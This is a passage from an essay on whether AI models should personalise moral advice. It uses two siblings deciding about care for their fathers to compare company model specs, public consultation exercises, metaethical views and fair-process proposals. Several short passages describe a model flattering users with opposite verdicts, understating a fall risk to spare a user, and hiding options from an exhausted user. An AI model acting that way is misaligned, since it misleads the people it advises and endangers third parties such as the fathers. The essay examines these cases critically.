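| OpenAI's Model Spec | It can plan care at home from his point of view | It may adapt its tone, but should stay objective |
| Claude's constitution | It can help on his terms, while considering his father's safety | It has to judge what he would want |
| US order | It may reflect his view, because he prompted it | Unclear, unless he can see that the model is doing this |
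| Kirk and colleagues' tiers | He may set this, within the law and the company's rules | Depends on the company's rules |

All four would probably allow the saved instruction. They differ more when the model guesses, and OpenAI's rule is the clearest for that case. It would prevent the model from presenting Martin's duty as settled just because he once complained about care homes.

The rules also differ on what Martin can stop the model from mentioning. Suppose the model has good evidence that his father can't safely be alone at night. OpenAI's rule against withholding important information is a user-level default, so Martin could in principle tell the model to leave the evidence out. But OpenAI has also promised users easy access to safety-critical information, and its model should consider how its advice affects other people. Claude should also weigh the father's interests, and would probably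 mention the danger once and then help with the plan. Both companies therefore leave the model some room to warn Martin, but neither document specifies exactly when the safety of someone outside the conversation should override a user's instruction.

None of these rules lets Martin decide what the model tells Nora. If he wants the default to change for everyone, he has to persuade the company or take part in one of its attempts to consult the public.

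### Asking a thousand people

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The votes divided them into two opinion groups. The researchers favoured statements with support in both groups, a form of bridging, and used them to write a public constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution, which was then a list of short principles. In January 2026 it replaced that list with its current constitution.

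The researchers left some statements out of the rules because the two groups disagreed about them. One was that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The method produced rules that most people could accept, but it couldn't settle the kind of dispute that Martin and Nora have.

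OpenAI has run similar exercises. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and commented on proposed rules. OpenAI said the results had informed some changes but didn't yet reflect broad perspectives. In August 2025 it reported on a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with the Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI used some of the disagreements to revise the text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the process with several modest improvements in September 2025, including clearer language about when a model may keep its instructions confidential.

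The main weakness is that the company chooses the questions, decides how to count the answers and selects which suggestions to adopt, so participants can influence the rules but can't overrule the company. The number of participants is a smaller problem. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure the share of a population that supports a rule to within about 3 percentage points, however large the population is. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the margin would be about 14 points, because the sample would include only about 50 of its members. People who join online studies also aren't a random sample of users.

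### Do companies have the right to set these rules?

Critics can argue that company rules lack legitimacy, meaning that the people who write them have no right to expect others to accept them. Users can't elect or remove the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad group of the company's staff approves the final text. The October 2025 version opens with goals that include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, and OpenAI says these goals should guide the interpretation of unclear rules. Its own interests could therefore affect the cases in which users most need an impartial answer. The same version forbids the model from pursuing revenue for the company, which limits this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

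The usual reply is that someone must set the defaults. When Nora asks about her father without any saved instructions, the model has to recommend something, list the options or refuse, and each of these is a default. If a company wrote no rules, the defaults would come from its training data and raters, and nobody could read them. OpenAI similarly says that a published text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or deliberate. If Grok's users could have read everything that shaped its answers in July 2025, they would have had less need to guess why it praised Hitler.

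This reply shows that there must be defaults, but not that a company should have the final word on them. A town needs speed limits, but that doesn't mean the largest car manufacturer should set them. Companies have a better claim to choose defaults that users can see and easily change. If Nora dislikes a cautious default on medical questions, she can adjust it, so it matters little who chose it. Their claim is weaker when users can't change the rule, or when it affects someone who doesn't use the product, such as Martin's sister.

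The alternatives have problems too. The US order came from an elected president, but it defined neutrality in a way many citizens would reject. The public exercises reached agreement partly by leaving out what people disagreed about. Being elected or consulting the public gives a rule-maker a better claim to be heard, but people with a reasonable objection still need a way to challenge the rule.

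OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law to settle unforeseen disputes. But under a real constitution, independent courts interpret the text and can rule against the government. OpenAI itself writes the Spec, trains models on it, interprets it and publishes its own tests of whether the models comply. Anthropic combines similar roles. Outsiders have no agreed standard for judging these documents, since *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them.

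A company could give up some of this control without putting every answer to a public vote. It could let an independent body hear complaints that a model had broken the company's published rules, inspect the evidence and publish its decisions. If Nora suspected that ChatGPT had slanted an answer because of a memory, the body could run the question with and without that memory. But if she objected to the default, the body would also need the power to make the company defend or reconsider it.

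## Can a model that answers users differently have values of its own?

A company could let both users have their way. Martin believes that children owe their parents care, so the model would tell him he ought to look after his father at home. Nora puts her work first, so it would tell her she has no such duty. Their fathers are equally frail, and Martin and Nora have the same income and help available. Both would like their answers, and neither would press thumbs-down again.

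If a family friend told them these two things on the same afternoon, we would suspect that the friend had no view about what children owe their parents, or was hiding one to please them. We can suspect the same of a model without supposing that it has an inner life. Its values, for this purpose, are the standards that its answers meet whoever is asking, and these two answers share no standard about duty to parents. But whether they contradict each other depends on what a moral claim is, which is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of morality rather than particular duties.

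### Realism, relativism and expressivism

Moral realists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts, and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) begins with the example of the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise. Realists take this claim at face value, as they would the claim that a certain cat is black. On this view, at most one of the model's two answers is true, so the model has misinformed Martin, Nora or both.

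Realists don't have to know which. Some think most moral disagreements come from disagreements about ordinary facts, from emotion and self-interest, or from people talking past each other. Martin and Nora may be talking past each other. If he means that a son must see that his father is well cared for, and she means that a daughter needn't do the caring herself, both could be right, and the model could tell them so. Other realists accept that some moral disagreements are fundamental, and more careful wording won't resolve those.

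Relativism looks more promising for the model, but it may not make both answers true. Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group (*Moral Relativism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Martin and Nora may well belong to the same group. If they grew up in the same town and attend the same church, one moral code applies to both, and again at most one answer is true. Both could be true only if each individual's values determined what that individual ought to do, but then it is hard to explain how people can discover that their own values were mistaken, as they sometimes think they have.

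It also matters whose standards count. Agent relativists judge a person by that person's own standards, so they could accept both answers if Martin and Nora had different standards. Appraiser relativists, who are more common, use the standards of whoever makes the judgement. Here the model makes both judgements, so the same standards apply to both and the answers contradict each other again.

The philosopher David Wong defends a more moderate relativism. He thinks several moralities can be true, but only within limits set by human needs and the need to cooperate. True moralities often share values but rank them differently, which seems to be the case with Martin and Nora. Wong also thinks any plausible morality requires people to return good for good in some proportion. That would count against telling Nora that she owes nothing to the father who brought her up, but it wouldn't mean she has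 to repay him by giving up her job.

Expressivists deny that moral sentences mainly describe anything. In the simplest version, calling an act wrong is like booing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes more developed versions, including Allan Gibbard's. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard argued that judging an act means accepting some norms and ruling out others. The model's answer to Martin rules out every set of norms that doesn't require a child in his position to provide care at home, and its answer to Nora rules out every set that does. No set of norms is compatible with both answers, so nobody could accept them together, even if neither is false.

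R. M. Hare thought a moral judgement prescribes the same thing for every relevantly similar case. On his account, anyone who sincerely tells Martin that he ought to stay at home with his father is committed to telling Nora the same if her case is relevantly similar. A model may have no attitudes to express, in which case its moral sentences don't express anyone's conviction, and a user who takes them for sincere advice has misunderstood them.

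### Advice that starts with "if"

The model can avoid the conflict by making its advice conditional. It can tell Martin that if children owe their parents personal care, looking after his father comes first, and explain how to arrange the care. It can tell Nora that if her work has the stronger claim, a good care home nearby is a sensible choice, and explain how to find one.

A person can accept both pieces of advice without settling the metaethical dispute. A realist can agree about what follows from a moral view while thinking the view is false, just as an atheist can explain what Catholic teaching implies. For a relativist, each answer describes what a particular set of values recommends, and people with other values can agree with the description. For an expressivist, describing what some norms require is different from endorsing them.

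When the model says what a view implies, though, its wording should leave open whether the view is correct. "Since you believe you owe him care, you ought to look after him" suggests that Martin's belief creates the duty. But a man who believes he must avenge an insult doesn't have a duty to take revenge because of that belief.

Conditional advice also needn't be what the user hoped for. Martin believes that children owe their parents care, but this belief doesn't specify where the parents should receive it. If his father can't be safe at home at night, Martin's own principle may be a reason to choose the care home he told the model to stop suggesting.

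The main drawback is that conditional advice leaves the user to decide whether to accept the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection to relativism, that calling suicide right for people who live under a certain moral code only describes what the code permits and gives no one guidance on what to do. If Nora is unsure whether she owes her father care, advice that begins "if you don't" is of little use to her.

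A model can also give advice conditional on any values. It could accurately work out how a man who thinks daughters must obey their fathers should stop his daughter from leaving home. A model that did this for everyone would value accuracy and perhaps nothing else. If the developer makes it refuse, the refusal relies on a moral view that the model applies to everyone, including people who reject that view.

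### Can the principles stay the same?

Defenders of personalization can reply that people with firm principles often give different people different answers. A doctor prescribes penicillin to one patient and a different antibiotic to another who is allergic to it. She may plan an operation without a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids one. A teacher may push one pupil and reassure another. The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for an assistant's role could likewise stay the same while the answers differ between users.

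This reply is consistent with realism. Someone might apply the same principle to two societies, judge polygamy right in one and wrong in the other because its consequences differ, and believe that both judgements are true without qualification.

Nora's belief that she has no duty counts as a circumstance, like an allergy, when she is planning her own life. The doctor respects the Jehovah's Witness's belief because patients have a right to refuse treatment of their own bodies. But people's beliefs about what they owe others don't usually change what they owe. If Nigel stops believing in promises, he still has to keep the one he made. Other facts could change what Nora owes, such as a promise to her father, a brother who lives next door, or her father's own wish to move. The comparison with a doctor therefore supports giving Martin and Nora different plans, but not different verdicts about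 the duties of children in the same position.

### Two tests for different answers

A developer could first ask whether a morally relevant difference between users explains why the model answers them differently. To check, it can change one fact about the user at a time, see which changes alter the answer, and ask whether those facts should matter. Neuman suggests testing fairness in a similar way, by swapping demographic labels while keeping material circumstances the same and seeing whether the model's judgements change.

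The answers that Martin and Nora originally complained about fail this test because they differed only through random variation between runs. They would also have failed if they had differed because Nora is a woman. A single pair of answers isn't enough to distinguish these two causes, so the developer would have to ask the question many times for each kind of user.

The second test is whether the company could show each user the other's answer and the real reason for it. With the two flat verdicts, the company would have to tell Martin that the model had told Nora what she wanted to hear, which was that she had no duty. Martin would then have good reason to doubt what the model had told him. With conditional advice, the company could say that the model helped Nora choose a care home because she had asked for help on the basis that her work came first. Martin might still think Nora was wrong,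 but he would have no reason to think the model had misled him.

Wong has defended a related principle, that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify this to them if they were rational and well informed. The second test should also assume rational, well-informed users, because some user will object to almost any answer. It also shouldn't expose anyone's private conversations, so the company could show Martin the answer that an invented user with Nora's values would get.

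| Why the answers differ | Is there a relevant difference? | Could each user see the other's answer and the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| One father wants to stay at home and the other wants to move | Yes | Yes |
| Each user asked for a plan based on stated values | Yes | Yes |
| Each user wants a different verdict on what all children owe | No | No |
| One user finds the true risk of a fall upsetting, so the model gives a lower figure | No | No |
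| The model thinks one user is too exhausted to consider every option | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Both users enjoy praise for their opinions and know they are getting it | No | Yes |

The last two cases show why the developer needs both tests. A user's exhaustion may be a good reason to shorten an answer, but if she learned that the model had hidden options because she was exhausted, she might feel that it had treated her like a child. And a model that flatters users who are happy to be flattered can pass the second test while giving them opposite answers to the same question.

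Both tests compare users, so they could leave out the two fathers. The developer can include them by counting each father's needs and wishes among the relevant facts, and by asking whether it could defend the answer to him as well.

### Gârbacea's case for personal preferences

The two tests leave room for a lot of personalization, and Gârbacea argues in her June 2026 paper that developers should make much more use of it. One of her several arguments, besides the one from Arrow's theorem, is that a pooled model serves an "average user" who may not exist. People with minority preferences on several questions of style get a model that suits them badly on each of those questions.

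A short calculation supports her. Suppose there are three questions of style, each splitting users 60 to 40, and that a user's preference on one doesn't predict the others. The share of users who are in the majority on all three is

$$0.6^3 = 0.216$$

A model that follows every majority would therefore fit only about 22% of users completely. Gârbacea compares this to making shoes in a single size. She says personalization can help people with unusual preferences without making the service worse for anyone else. She cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a test of personalized language tasks. Cost is now less of an obstacle, since one system can serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor.

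She also worries about uniformity. In one study she cites, the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after people used language models extensively. Pooling may have contributed, but so may a developer's decision to make neutrality the default.

Her argument works best for style and expertise, which supply many of her examples. Different shoes can suit different people, but two verdicts about what children owe their parents can contradict each other. The LaMP results don't show that personalized moral advice is better. Personalization can also make other people worse off, either because the advice affects them, as Nora's decision affects her father, or because they care what the model tells strangers, as Martin does.

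Gârbacea argues that a model can vary its style and emphasis for different users while keeping the same commitments to accuracy, safety and ethical behaviour. She is answering the objection that personalization would destroy shared standards, because nobody could audit the models or hold a company to account for them if everybody had a different one. She adds that pooled models already behave inconsistently.

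The first part of the reply is right, because an auditor can check whether every version of a model gives the same risk of a fall, even if each words it differently. The second part is weaker, because inconsistency in today's models is a reason to fix them rather than accept more of it. A commitment to ethical behaviour also gives little guidance when users disagree about what is ethical.

She proposes bounded personalization, which divides a model's behaviour into three categories. Users can freely change its style, level of detail and other things that mainly affect themselves. Facts, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others must stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between. A model may personalize its answers on them if users can see, control and challenge the personalization, and if the developer guards against reinforcing harmful patterns.

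The care-home question falls into two categories. It depends on the user's values, so the model may personalize the answer with safeguards, but a bad decision could harm the father, so the answer should be the same for everyone. The sensible solution is to give both users the same safety information and give each a different plan.

Gârbacea also wants models to expose users to views they don't share. She suggests that a model could satisfy a user's preferences as far as possible while still providing a minimum diversity of views. Somebody has to choose that minimum, and users who could set it to zero would have no guarantee of seeing other views.

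### Do the bounds bring back the problem of pooling?

If every user could change a limit on a model's behavior, that limit would only be a default. The limits therefore have to be the same for users who disagree, and somebody has to combine those users' views to set them.

Suppose 55 users agree with Martin, 45 agree with Nora, and the developer asks them to rank three rules.

| Rule | The 55 | The 45 |
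|---|---|---|
| The model tells everyone to provide care at home | 1 | 3 |
| The model bases its advice on each user's values | 2 | 2 |
| The model recommends a care home to everyone | 3 | 1 |

The first rule beats the second by 55 votes to 45. It also wins the Borda count, with 110 points against 100 for personalization and 90 for the third rule. Personalization loses under both methods, although nobody ranks it last. Letting users vote on the bounds can therefore produce the same result as pooling their answers did.

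The developer could avoid this by counting only what people want for themselves. All 100 users would then support personalization, since each would get the advice they prefer. This is close to Dworkin's proposal to leave out external preferences. But the developer can't apply this rule to every bound, because bounds exist partly to protect other people. A user's objection to a model that helps strangers make weapons is also an external preference. The developer therefore has to look at the reasons behind the votes and distinguish disapproval of Nora's way of life from evidence that her father is in danger.

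Real attempts to write common rules have met similar conflicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined principles that the public proposed in Anthropic's 2023 exercise. One was that AI should accept people of every race, religion and sexual orientation, and another was that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Some people might support both, but the two would often favour different answers. The paper also argues that such principles are often too vague to follow, and that different base models trained under the same rules may turn out quite differently.

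Still, people can agree on bounds more easily than on answers, because there are fewer bounds and people can support the same one for different reasons. Martin might want the model to warn every user about an unsafe home because children must protect their parents, while Nora might want the same warning because adults need accurate information.

Gârbacea thinks the bounds can be legitimate if people set them through open deliberation and can challenge them afterwards, as they do with laws. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) explains that in law, a democratic authority makes general rules, which gain specific meaning as people apply them to cases. People can then agree on what a rule requires in practice while still disagreeing about values. For a model, people could discuss whether a particular answer about a particular father broke a rule, which is easier than agreeing on a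 definition of harm. But the companies that now set the bounds are not democratic authorities, and Gârbacea doesn't specify who should replace them.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true ones. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he explained why surveying people's moral beliefs isn't enough to find such principles. Even if everyone agreed, we could still ask whether they were right, and some widely shared moral beliefs of the past now look mistaken.

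*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that two common goals for AI, doing what people intend and being helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to models that work in many areas and affect several parties. Martin's intentions, for example, don't determine how much weight his sister's objections should get, and a model can't determine from the word "harmless" whether moving a reluctant father into a care home would harm him.

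Their deeper objection is that neither goal takes seriously the need to justify a model's behavior to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about what is valuable. They propose that models follow principles produced by fair processes. These principles can take context into account, so a tutoring model and a medical one needn't behave alike. In an earlier essay, Gabriel argued that some AI systems must also support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

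On this account, a model can have values of its own and still give different users different advice. It would apply the same principles to Martin and Nora, and the company could defend those principles to both of them without claiming to know what children owe their parents. A moral realist can accept this, since there may be a truth about Nora's duty that a shared adviser should not announce.

One candidate for a fair process is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, 2023). People behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. They did so mainly because they thought more about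 fairness, not because of their politics or attitude to risk.

If we extend that result to the care-home question, someone who might turn out to be Martin, Nora or either of their fathers would have reason to protect the fathers first. A father could lose his home or be injured, and he has no part in the conversation. This person would probably want every answer to cover the father's safety and wishes, whatever the user's values. This person would also have reason to reject a rule that made the model press one view of family duty on everyone, since they might turn out to hold the other view.

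A company can't convene a panel for every question. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that a model use less resource-intensive approximations of the agreement people would reach through fair deliberation. This would be practical, but the model's estimate of what Martin would accept might be wrong, and he couldn't correct it unless the company disclosed it.

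A fair process can still produce a bad principle, as a realist may object, and Gabriel's point about past consensus supports this. People therefore need to be able to revise the principles. But a company that chose principles by itself could be just as mistaken, and it would have weaker grounds for expecting users to accept them.

Unequal power is a more serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a few people hold great power over the rest, it may be prudent for the weaker side to accept an agreement that has no real moral authority. If a company controls the process, users may accept its principles only because they need the product. People also disagree about what makes a process fair, including whether somebody should represent the fathers.

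Even good principles might not control what a model does. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to three sources: training goals that don't capture what people want, a lack of information about how the system behaves, and conflicts between the people whose interests are at stake. A fair process mainly addresses the third, and reducing one source doesn't necessarily reduce the others. A company could agree with its users that memory must never change a model's moral verdicts and still train a model in which it does, without anyone noticing. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs ongoing institutions through which affected people can contest decisions.

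Suppose Nora now asks directly whether she has a duty to look after her father at home. If the model follows principles that the company could defend to both users, it should give her the same verdict it would give Martin, or the same refusal to give one. It might say that most moral outlooks require children to do something for a parent who raised them, and explain why thoughtful people disagree about whether this includes giving up a job. It could then help her plan according to her own values. Martin may think the answer about her father is too weak, but he would get the same one if he asked. The model shouldn't treat every moral question as open, however. For example, no principle that is fair to everyone could permit slavery.
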